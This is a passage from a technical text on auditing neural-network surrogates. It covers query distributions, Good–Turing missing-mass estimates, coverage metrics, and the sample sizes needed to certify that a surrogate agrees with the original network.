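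A generative model, which learns to produce new examples like those it was trained on, keeps more of the dependence between features. People use such models in distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher. *PRISM* (2025) used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make 140,000 images. A student trained on them was slightly less accurate than a network trained on all 1.28 million real images in ImageNet. But if the generator never learned to produce some rare kind of input, using it to make more queries won't cover that kind.

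Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) compared sources of queries in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*. They trained smaller networks, the students, on the teacher's scores for about as many images as were in the teacher's training set. The table gives the percentage of real test images that the student classified correctly. "Balanced" means that they chose the images so that the teacher assigned about the same number to each class.

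| Images used as queries | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pixel noise | 81.6 | 33.5 | 14.4 |
| Uniform pixel noise, balanced | 92.9 | 70.2 | 31.3 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 97.8 | 80.9 | 40.5 |
| House numbers and other photographs, balanced | 98.8 | 81.6 | 64.9 |
| The teacher's own training images | 99.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 |

Chance is 10 per cent, so the student learned almost nothing from plain noise on CIFAR-10, though it learned a surprising amount on MNIST. One likely reason is that scores reveal the teacher's slopes even where the label never changes, and digits are easy enough that a few linear functions can classify many of them. Balancing helped because noise images fell very unevenly among the teacher's classes, as concentration predicts. Photographs unrelated to the task did better than noise, presumably because they share edges and smooth areas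 with the real images. The claim in *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) that arbitrary data cannot replace data resembling the original fits the CIFAR-10 results but is too strong for easy tasks. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, and the students were networks rather than readable models.

Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019) measured fidelity on both synthetic queries and real data in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*. They copied a network that predicts loan defaults from 50 attributes. The copy disagreed with the network on 4.2 per cent of synthetic queries but on 45 per cent of the real loans, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between two classes. Both models were right about 63 per cent of the time, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the disagreement. In a mortgage example, the disagreement was 3.5 per cent on synthetic queries and 15 per cent on real data,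 while in another it was 9 per cent on both.

Synthetic queries can also overstate how often a copy disagrees with the original. One logistic-regression copy of a breast-cancer classifier disagreed with it on 6 per cent of real cases but, by the paper's figures, on about 32 per cent of synthetic ones. Disagreement also depends on the form of the surrogate. A decision tree trained on a million synthetic queries to a linear classifier with many inputs disagreed with the classifier on half of the real data, whereas a logistic regression, which can represent a linear boundary exactly, disagreed on almost none. For data with many features, Unceta and colleagues recommend normally distributed queries over uniform ones, because normal queries resemble standardised data more closely. But drawing each feature independently from a normal distribution still ignores correlations, so it can produce an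 applicant with more overdue accounts than total accounts.

Some methods use earlier answers to choose later queries. Unceta, Palacios and colleagues tested one in *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019). It draws uniform points until two get different labels, repeatedly halves the segment between them to close in on the boundary, and then walks along the boundary. This worked well for copies with a linear boundary, but uniform sampling worked best for decision trees, which need a query in every region that gets its own leaf. Uniform sampling had an advantage in these comparisons because the test points were also uniform. In high dimensions, nearly all uniform points may get the same label, so the boundary method may never find the two differently labeled points it needs to start.

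An auditor can divide the query budget among several sources, but should report a separate fidelity figure for each. If 90 per cent of the test queries for the loan copy had been synthetic and 10 per cent real, the pooled disagreement would have been about 8 per cent, which matches neither the synthetic rate nor the real one. A guarantee for one distribution extends to another only under extra conditions, and no calculation can recover information about inputs the sampling distribution never produces.

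## Estimating how much a sample has missed

A sample provides evidence about the regions it missed. If almost every sampled input was the only one in its region, the next input from the same distribution will probably land in a new region. The probability that it does is called the missing mass, and it equals the total probability of all the unvisited regions. An auditor can estimate it without knowing how many regions there are.

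### Leaving one input out

The obvious way to measure the missing mass is to draw more inputs and see how often they land somewhere new. The inputs already drawn can do the same job. Set one of the n inputs aside and check whether any of the other n − 1 fell in its region. If none did, it would have been a discovery had it come last. Do this for every input in turn. The discoveries are exactly the inputs that are alone in their region, so if f₁ is the number of regions visited exactly once,

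missing mass ≈ f₁/n.

Suppose that, of ten random queries to the seven-region network, four land in one region, three in another and one in each of three more. Then f₁ is 3, and the estimated chance that the next query lands in a new region is 0.3.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) derives it by leaving one point out. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, their order doesn't matter, so each input is as likely to be alone in its region as the last input is to land in a region the others missed. The average of f₁/n is therefore exactly the average missing mass after n − 1 inputs. The nth input lowers that average by the sum of p²(1 − p)^(n−1) over all regions, where p is a region's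 probability, and this sum is never more than 1/n.

The auditor does need to see which hidden units are on, because labels alone don't reveal when two inputs share a region.

### The size of the error

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most 5/(n − 2) for every distribution, and they credit Robbins with a sharper bound of 1/n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst case is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, and that every other estimator has a worst case of at least 0.25/n. With n = 7,896 inputs, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.009.

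For a confidence bound, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the missing mass to facts in training data, adds up three gaps:

- Moving one input changes f₁ by at most 2, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps f₁/n within √(2 ln(4/δ)/n) of its average, except with probability δ/2.
- The average of f₁/n is within 1/n of the average missing mass.
- The missing mass is within √(ln(4/δ)/n) of its own average, again except with probability δ/2. This step needs a separate proof, because moving one input out of a very probable region can change the missing mass a great deal. McAllester and Ortiz gave one in 2003, and Berend and Kontorovich another in 2013.

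Since 1 + √2 is less than 2.42, the missing mass M satisfies

|M − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. An auditor who only wants a lower limit can use M ≥ f₁/n − 1/n − 2.14 √(ln(2/δ)/n).

These bounds are weak when the missing mass is tiny. With 10 million queries and 95 per cent confidence, the two-sided margin is 0.0016, so even f₁ = 0 only shows that the missing mass is below 0.16 per cent. The estimate can also have a large relative error. Suppose one region has probability 1 − 1/(10n) and many small ones share the rest. About 90 per cent of samples of size n fall entirely in the large region, which makes the estimate zero even though the missing mass is positive. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator keeps the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass close to 1 for every distribution,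 however large the sample.

### The credit network's missing mass

Sudjianto and colleagues trained on 7,896 of 9,871 credit records, and the training records fell in 7,423 regions. They don't say how many regions contained a single record, but the two totals put bounds on that number, f₁. The other 7,423 − f₁ regions contain at least two records each, so f₁ + 2(7,423 − f₁) ≤ 7,896, which means f₁ is at least 6,950. It is at most 7,422, with the remaining 474 records all in one region. The Good–Turing estimate, f₁/7,896, is therefore between 0.88 and 0.94. The one-sided bound at 95 per cent confidence subtracts 0.046, which would leave a missing mass of at least 0.83.

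But the bound assumes that the rows have no influence on the regions, and here they had a lot. Training used the rows to set the weights, and the weights determine the regions. If training drew boundaries between these particular rows, they share regions less often than new applicants would, and the estimate is too high. (A fifth of the rows served only to decide when to stop training, so they had much less influence, but the published count doesn't separate them.)

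We can solve this problem by running each of the 1,975 held-out rows through the finished network and checking whether any training row has the same activation pattern. The network and the training rows are fixed by then, so each held-out row is an independent trial, and the share with new patterns estimates the missing mass however training changed the regions. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share is within 0.031 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. Sudjianto and colleagues define the sets of patterns that training and test rows produce, but they don't report the overlap.

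Results on test images suggest that new inputs land in new regions. If a share R of a sample's inputs fall in already visited regions (its redundancy ratio), the argument above gives f₁/n ≥ 1 − 2R. He and colleagues measured a ratio of about 0.04 on CIFAR-10 test images in their narrowest five-layer networks, which puts the estimate f₁/n at 0.92 or more. In wider networks the ratio fell almost to zero, so the estimate approached 1. More than 80 per cent of their random inputs to MNIST networks repeated a region, so the estimate for those inputs was below 0.2.

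### Predicting how many regions are left to find

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a second trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) explains that the answer is the missing mass if the second trip catches only one butterfly, and gives the total number of species if the trip is endless. Most practical questions are about trips between these two extremes.

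Good and Toulmin found an estimate for a second sample r times the size of the first. Take a region that the first sample visits λ times on average, and treat the number of visits as Poisson, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. The first sample misses the region with probability e^(−λ), and the second finds it with probability 1 − e^(−rλ). Expanding the second factor as a power series turns the product into

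rλe^(−λ) − r²λ²e^(−λ)/2! + r³λ³e^(−λ)/3! − …

Here λᵏe^(−λ)/k! is the probability that the first sample visits the region exactly k times. Summing over all regions and replacing each average with the observed count gives

new regions ≈ r f₁ − r² f₂ + r³ f₃ − …,

where f_k is the number of regions visited exactly k times. For the credit network, doubling the number of rows (r = 1) should reveal between about 6,500 and 7,400 new regions, if the training rows behave like new ones.

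The formula becomes unreliable when r is much above 1. At r = 3, a single region visited ten times changes the forecast by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reduces these weights and proves that the resulting estimates work until r is proportional to log n, and that no method can go further without extra assumptions. With n samples, one can therefore forecast discoveries up to roughly n log n samples.

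For the credit rows, n log n is about 71,000, but forecasts get much worse before that point. Ignoring constant factors, the error rate that Eriksson quotes for these estimators gives a worst-case error of about 6 per cent of the number of added rows at r = 2, and 44 per cent at r = 9. Even with a year of queries to a copy of the credit network (2.5 × 10¹⁸), the estimators could at best forecast discoveries up to about 10²⁰ queries, far short of the network's estimated region count, roughly 3 × 10³⁵.

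No sample can put an upper limit on the total number of regions without assumptions, because any number of unseen regions might have a combined probability too small for any of them to show up. Chao1, a standard estimate of the total, is S + f₁²/(2f₂), where S is the number of regions seen so far, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Some versions multiply the second term by (n − 1)/n, where n is the sample size, but this makes almost no difference here. For the credit rows, the smallest estimate is about 58,000 regions, from f₁ = 6,950 and f₂ = 473. The first layer alone has 1.1 trillion regions, although applicants may never reach most of them.

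Longer forecasts require an assumption about unseen regions. Eriksson assumes a power law, under which the number of new regions is about S((1 + r)^α − 1), and estimates α as f₁/S. For the credit rows, α is at least 0.936. The missing mass then shrinks in proportion to n^(α−1), so halving it would take more than 50,000 times as many rows, or over 400 million. The power law also implies infinitely many regions, so it must eventually fail for a ReLU network, which has finitely many.

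### Species counts in software testing

Software testers already use these estimates in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through a program's code as a species. In its main example, the fuzzer AFL ran 63.6 million inputs through the image library libjpeg-turbo in 12 hours. It found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once, so the estimated missing mass was 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million. The credit network's figure is much higher, at least 0.88, because its rows hardly ever repeat a region, while AFL ran most paths thousands of times.

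The total number of paths was harder to estimate. The published figures imply Chao1 estimates of about 6,400 at 12 hours and 5,200 at 24 hours. AFL had found 5,392 paths within a week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low. *STADS* estimated path coverage at 24 hours as 97.9 per cent, but it was about 94 per cent of the final estimate of 5,408 paths.

*STADS* counts a crash on a path already seen as a new species, so the missing mass is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash. An auditor can similarly define a species as a region together with whether the surrogate agreed with the network there. The missing mass is then an upper limit on the chance that the next query reveals a disagreement in a region where none has been found.

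Real fuzzers violate the assumption of independent sampling because they use earlier inputs to choose later ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that the chance of hitting a particular error then rises over time. Estimates that ignore this significantly understate the remaining risk, according to the summary in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). An auditor who searches along decision boundaries has the same problem and should estimate the missing mass from a separate random sample.

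Counting pieces of code instead of paths causes the opposite error. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that the Good–Turing estimate overstates the risk when one input can reach many new pieces at once. Counting regions avoids this problem because each input falls in only one.

### Neuron coverage

Other testing methods measure coverage inside the network without estimating a probability. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network because almost every input runs the same lines. Neuron coverage varies more, and the 10,000 MNIST test images activated 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the units in three networks.

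A set of queries can reach full neuron coverage while visiting very few regions. In the seven-region network, the single query (1, 1) turns on all three units, so with a threshold of zero it gives 100 per cent neuron coverage from one region. The six-rule surrogate passes this test even though it is wrong throughout the triangle. For the credit network, 160 well-chosen queries, one per unit, would be enough for full coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes finer criteria, such as those of DeepGauge, which divide each unit's output range into k sections. These raise the number of targets to 160 × k but still mostly ignore which units are on together.

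The experimental evidence is also mostly unfavourable. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues altered two standard attack algorithms to also raise neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) likewise found coverage a poor indicator of faults, and the replication in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found coverage-driven testing less effective than following the network's gradients. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the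 tests in earlier, more favourable studies found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that their high coverage was probably incidental.

Most of these studies count only successful attacks as faults, which is a narrow definition. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a test set made up only of attacks can reveal many faults while covering little ordinary behaviour. So a weak correlation doesn't make coverage worthless, and Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim that it does. With a correlation this weak, though, high coverage is no evidence that few faults remain.

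Kim and colleagues mainly criticise Neural Coverage, a 2023 criterion that avoids thresholds by adding up the variances and covariances of the units' outputs. Its value can fall when a tester adds inputs. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Its inventors proposed updating the value only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. The true missing mass avoids both problems because it lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the sample grows.

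### Unvisited regions where the surrogate is right

A missing mass of 0.88 means that the next applicant has an 88 per cent chance of falling in a region that contains no earlier row. The surrogate's chance of being wrong may be lower, because it can be right in regions that no query reached. For example, if every query to the seven-region network has x and y both negative, the surrogate is still right in five of the six regions the queries missed. The credit network's many regions may also behave much alike, as the merging results suggest for applicants similar to those in the data.

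The missing mass depends on how finely the network divides its inputs, and this can change without any change in behaviour. For example, if a thousand hidden units with zero output weights are added, the network still computes exactly the same function, but the new boundaries cut its regions into smaller pieces and the missing mass rises.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the leave-one-out estimate to distances. The share of sampled inputs with no other sampled input within a distance s estimates the chance that the next input will be more than s from all of them. This hardly helps for noise images in 784 dimensions, because they are so far apart that the estimate is close to 1 for any s below 10.

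If the missing mass is high, the auditor can't establish the surrogate's fidelity region by region. Even a proof that the surrogate is correct in every region containing a credit row would cover only about 6 to 12 per cent of new applicants. A low missing mass doesn't establish fidelity either, because sampling a point in a region doesn't check the whole region. To find out how often the surrogate is wrong, the auditor has to compare its outputs with the network's on fresh inputs, whichever regions they fall in.

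## What a sample can certify about a surrogate

A few thousand fresh random inputs are enough to put a firm limit on how often a surrogate disagrees with the network on the distribution those inputs came from. With many features, that limit rarely extends to a different distribution. Checking every piece of the surrogate separately takes far more inputs. No finite number of queries can prove agreement on every input unless the auditor knows something else about the network.

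### Average agreement

Fix the surrogate, then draw n new inputs independently from the distribution the claim is about. For each input, record 1 if the surrogate and the network disagree and 0 if they agree. Let p be the true disagreement rate and p̂ the share of ones in the sample. Since p̂ is an average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, as it did to the mean brightness of a noise image. Counting deviations in both directions,

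P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of error the auditor will accept, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ)/(2t²).

For a margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01) at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), n is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 fresh inputs. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs.

This formula does not depend on the number of features or regions, because each query gives one yes-or-no answer and the sample only has to estimate how often the answer is yes. The same 18,400 inputs are therefore enough for the seven-region network, the credit network and the digit network. The estimate also remains valid when the missing mass is high. If 88 per cent of new applicants fall in regions that contain no earlier row, about 88 per cent of the test applicants will too, so the test gives those regions their proper weight.

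The credit dataset, however, has only about half as many rows as a one-point margin needs.

If the test finds no disagreements at all, a simpler calculation gives a much tighter limit. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

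By the rule of three, if a sample of 10,000 inputs shows no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 1.2 per cent. One disagreement in the sample raises the 0.03 per cent limit to 0.047 per cent, and five raise it to 0.105 per cent.

About ln(1/δ)/ε random tests are enough to catch, with probability at least 1 − δ, a fault that appears in more than a fraction ε of cases. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses this as the baseline for auditing whether a model's prediction ever depends on a particular feature. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. A single query is enough if the auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier and its owner truthfully supplies the nearest input with a different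 label. Random testing makes no assumptions about the model, so it can't reduce the number of queries in this way.

For numerical scores, the auditor can choose a tolerance and count any larger difference as a disagreement. To certify the average difference, the auditor needs a limit on how large any single difference can be. Otherwise one input in a million could account for most of the average, and the sample would probably not include it.

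### Testing on the queries that chose the surrogate

Both calculations assume that the auditor fixed the surrogate before drawing the test inputs. If the auditor also used those inputs to choose the surrogate, part of its score is luck. Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 surrogates on the same 1,000 queries. If each surrogate truly agrees with the network on 95 per cent of inputs and their mistakes are unrelated, the best one will appear to agree on about 97 per cent.

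Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a general version of this for models that predict the results of expensive experiments. If the prediction errors average zero and have typical size σ, the highest of N candidates' predictions is too high by up to 2σ√(ln N) on average. This overestimate can grow that fast when the errors are normally distributed.

The usual correction makes the bound hold for every candidate at once. With K candidates, the chance that at least one measured rate is off by t or more is at most K times the bound for a single candidate. The required sample size becomes ln(2K/δ)/(2t²), and the upper limit on the disagreement rate after n samples with no disagreements becomes ln(K/δ)/n.

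K has to count every surrogate the procedure could have produced. Suppose the surrogate is a decision tree with 15 splits, the size of one of Bastani and colleagues' diabetes trees, built on the credit network's 35 features with 100 possible thresholds for each. Each split then has 3,500 options, the tree can have about 9.7 million shapes, and its 16 leaves can be labeled in 2¹⁶ ways. Multiplying the options for all 15 splits by the number of shapes and labelings gives about 10⁶⁵ possible trees.

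| Possible surrogates | Queries for a margin of one point | Limit after no disagreement in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 53,000 | 0.10% |
| 1 million | 87,500 | 0.17% |
| 10⁶⁵ (trees with 15 splits) | 766,000 | 1.5% |

The required number of queries grows with the logarithm of K, so even 10⁶⁵ trees raise it only about 42-fold. Testing the tree on 18,400 queries that played no part in building it still takes far fewer queries. An auditor who tests a surrogate, revises it and tests it again needs new queries for each test, because the earlier results influenced the revision.

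Ma and Zhao recommend a similar separation, in which a model's predictions may guide what to try next but every certified conclusion rests on true evaluations. They construct a search that treats the model's predictions as measurements and certifies the wrong candidate with probability one. A fidelity test therefore has to run the network itself on every test query.

### Carrying the result to other inputs

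Suppose the auditor tests the surrogate on a distribution P, but people will use it on a distribution Q. If no set of inputs is more than w times as likely under Q as under P, then the disagreement rate under Q is at most w times the rate under P, because this limit also applies to the set of inputs on which the two models disagree. The smallest valid w is the largest value of the density ratio q(x)/p(x). *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) uses this bound to show that a learned model's error grows by at most a factor of w.

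For example, w is 20 for a group that makes up 5 per cent of a bank's applicants, so a limit of 0.03 per cent for all applicants becomes 0.6 per cent for the group. In Unceta and colleagues' loan example, the copy disagreed with the network about 11 times as often on real loans as on synthetic queries, so w must have been at least about 11.

Using a surrogate to select inputs also changes their distribution. If someone draws N candidates and keeps the one the surrogate scores highest, w can be as large as N. Ma and Zhao show that an error rate of p on random candidates can become about Np on the selected ones. With p = 0.03 per cent and N = 1,000, the surrogate could be wrong on up to 26 per cent of the selected candidates if it gives its highest scores to the inputs it gets wrong.

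One solution is to test the selection procedure itself by repeatedly drawing a pool of candidates, letting the surrogate pick from it, and checking only the picks. About 300 correct picks in a row certify a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. Getting the same guarantee from random candidates would take 300,000 checks. In 432 experiments, the results of this test tracked how well the surrogates performed in actual searches, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. The rank correlation between R² and search performance was as low as 0.33.

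The density-ratio bound becomes useless when many features change slightly. If the features are independent under both distributions, the overall ratio is the product of the features' ratios. If each of those reaches 1.2, w is 1.2³⁵, or about 590, for the credit network's 35 features, and a limit of 0.03 per cent becomes 18 per cent. For the digit network's 784 features, w is 1.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁶², and the bound is far above 100 per cent.

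The ratio is larger still for a surrogate tested on noise and used on real images. Roughly half of MNIST digits have an average brightness of 0.13 or less, but fewer than one noise image in 10³⁵⁰ does, so w is more than 10³⁴⁹.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they compare patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't. Many of their methods require "strict overlap", which keeps the density ratio between the two groups bounded. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this assumption becomes more restrictive as the number of recorded characteristics grows. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that when there are many characteristics, the groups' means have to be almost equal on average across them. An auditor who assumes a moderate w for hundreds of features makes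 an equally strong assumption.

The auditor could instead reweight the test results, counting each input q(x)/p(x) times. This method, importance sampling, can work even when the ratio has no upper limit. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions the method takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. For independent features, D is the sum of the features' separate divergences, so the sample size grows exponentially with the number of features. If every feature is normally distributed and its mean shifts by half a standard deviation, each feature adds 1/8 to D. The required sample size is about 80 for 35 features and about 4 × 10⁴² for 784.

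Reweighting also requires the density ratio, which the auditor seldom knows. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) states that errors in estimating the ratio carry over into the result, and cites evidence that the correction can be fragile even when the shift looks minor. If fresh inputs from Q are available, testing on 18,400 of them is much simpler.

### Agreement in each piece

A surrogate can agree with the network 99 per cent of the time and still be wrong throughout one leaf. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much data it takes to check such pieces separately. In its set-up, a company has a binary classifier and explains each decision by giving a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the classifier there. The explanation method Anchors, for instance, gives a box and one label for all of it. An auditor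 receives only n random inputs with their labels and explanations, and can't choose any queries.

The local loss of an explanation is the probability that its rule disagrees with the classifier on a random input from its region. The auditor sets a threshold γ, such as 10 per cent, and estimates what share of inputs have explanations with a local loss of at least γ. The estimate may be off by up to ε₂, and inputs whose explanations have a local loss within a fraction ε₁ of γ may be counted or left out.

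The amount of data depends mainly on λ, the probability of the smallest explained region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditing method splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one part on the inputs from the other part that fall in their regions. Ignoring logarithms, it needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

inputs. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Measuring one local loss to within γε₁ takes about 1/(γ²ε₁²) inputs from the region, and each of those takes 1/λ draws on average.

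They also prove that the dependence on λ is nearly unavoidable. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. For almost any data distribution with a continuous feature, an auditor with fewer than about 1/(ελ^(1−cε)) inputs, where c is a constant, can fail at least a third of the time. As the tolerances shrink, the exponent on λ approaches 1, its value in the upper bound.

Suppose no region contains more than one sampled input. If the rules are wrong on 10 per cent of every region, about a tenth of the sample will show a disagreement. If they are instead perfect in half the regions and wrong on 20 per cent of each of the others, the sample will look the same. But with γ at 15 per cent, the share of bad explanations is zero in the first case and one half in the second. Two inputs per region would distinguish these cases, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct others that look identical until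 some region contains on the order of 1/ε sampled inputs.

The proof of the lower bound uses explanations that divide the input space into boxes and give each box a single label. A decision tree does the same, so the bound also applies to claims about a tree's individual leaves. It doesn't apply to estimating the tree's overall disagreement rate, which still takes 18,400 inputs.

A readable tree has few leaves, so the sample it needs is manageable. For a tree with 16 equally likely leaves, an auditor needs about 32,300 inputs per leaf, or 517,000 in total, to get a one-point margin in every leaf with 95 per cent confidence in all the results together. Any surrogate with k pieces has at least one piece with probability 1/k or less, so more pieces require a larger sample. A surrogate that copied the credit network's 7,423 listed linear models would need about 470 million applicants, even if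 its pieces were equally likely.

Unlike the auditor in this set-up, one who can query the network can generate inputs from a rare region, as TREPAN does along each branch of its tree, instead of waiting for them. The factor 1/λ then disappears, but the result applies to the generated inputs, which may not resemble real inputs from the same region.

Explained regions can also be extremely small. In another example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres with almost the same radius. The middle sphere has one label and the other two have the opposite label. Each explanation is a ball together with a linear classifier. They prove that in d ≥ 5 dimensions, for any explanation of a point on the outer sphere, either the classifier is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data.

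This is because a larger ball contains broad curved caps of two neighbouring spheres. We can pair each point on one cap with the point directly above it on the other. The two points have different labels but are so close together that a flat boundary seldom passes between them. The linear classifier therefore gets at least one point wrong in at least two thirds of the pairs, which is at least a third of the points on the caps. The caps hold at least half of the data in the ball, so the classifier is wrong on at least a sixth of that data.

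With d = 35 input variables, 3^(1−d) is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so after seeing such an explanation, an auditor would need at least 1.7 × 10¹⁶ random inputs, on average, to get another input from the explanation's region.

This result depends on the form of the explanation as well as on the data. A rule based on distance from the centre would classify all three spheres perfectly with two thresholds. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that common explanations of image classifiers also cover tiny regions, but did not measure this. They consider Anchors auditable for tabular data with few features.

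### Agreement on every input

No finite set of queries can rule out a small enough spike in the network's output. To build one, take a network whose d inputs run from 0 to 1, and choose any point y. For each input i, combine two ReLU units as

tᵢ = M max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ + 1/M) − 2M max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ).

This is zero until xᵢ comes within 1/M of yᵢ, rises to 1 at yᵢ, and then falls without limit. One more unit, in the next layer, computes

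s = max(0, t₁ + … + t_d − (d − 1)).

Each tᵢ is at most 1, so the sum can exceed d − 1 only if every tᵢ is positive. The spike s is therefore 1 at y and 0 wherever any input coordinate differs from y's by 1/M or more. Adding a multiple of s to the network's output changes it by any amount we choose at y and leaves it unchanged outside a small box around y.

For d inputs, the spike takes 2d + 1 extra units, which is 71 for 35 inputs and 1,569 for 784. Each hidden layer after the second needs one more unit to pass the value on, so the four-layer credit network would need 73 extra units. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) uses a slightly larger version of this construction.

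For any finite list of queries, we can choose a point y that is not on the list and make M large enough that no query falls in the box around y. The networks with and without the spike then have the same outputs on every query, but a surrogate that is right about one of them at y is wrong about the other. Choosing each query based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because the same outputs lead to the same next query.

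Random queries don't solve the problem either. If we divide the credit network's 35-dimensional box into 10³⁵ cells, each 0.1 wide, and put a spike in one of them at random, a year's 2.5 × 10¹⁸ queries would hit that cell with a probability of at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A network can therefore have behaviour that is infeasible to find by querying. This doesn't contradict the rule of three, which allows rare disagreements.

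Berner and colleagues calculate how many queries are needed to reconstruct every network of a given shape to within a fixed error on all inputs. For networks with 15 input variables, seven layers up to 45 units wide and weights no larger than 2, keeping the error to at most 1/1024 takes at least 10¹⁶⁰ queries. Checking a given surrogate is just as hard in the worst case, because the proof relies on spikes that no query hits. But to keep the average error small, the number of samples need only grow polynomially with the number of input variables.

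Their theorem means that every method fails on some network, but they leave open whether methods fail on typical networks. In experiments, they trained networks to imitate networks with random weights and one or three inputs. The largest error was clearly greater than the average because the error spiked between the sampled points. In a separate example with one input, a network trained on 1,000 points had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19. These cases show that narrow errors can arise without anyone designing them, but these networks are much smaller than the credit network.

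Sampling can fail to provide a guarantee about even a single input. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) shows that checking whether any small change to a known example would alter its label can take an unlimited number of queries, even for some simple kinds of classifier, whereas checking whether the example itself is labeled correctly takes one.

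Knowing something about the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) study functions of n yes-or-no features and look for k features whose values settle a prediction, whatever the others are. For an arbitrary function, this takes at least about 2ᵏ queries. If the function is monotone, meaning that switching a feature from no to yes never turns a positive answer negative, a method by Dana Angluin needs only n queries. With 35 features and k = 30, that is 35 queries instead of about a billion.

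### What a Lipschitz bound adds

A limit on the network's slopes rules out narrow, tall spikes. Suppose the difference between the network's score and the surrogate's is L-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the two scores are equal at a query, they differ by at most Lr at any input within distance r. A spike of height A must therefore extend at least A/L from its peak, so a grid with a query less than A/L from every input is certain to detect it.

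To certify agreement within ε everywhere, every input in the box has to be within ε/L of a query. A grid of small cubes with a query at each centre achieves this if the cubes have sides of 2ε/(L√d), which takes about

(L√d/(2ε))^d

queries. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 queries for two inputs, after rounding up to eight per side. It is 5 × 10⁵¹ for 35 inputs and 4 × 10¹⁶⁸² for 784.

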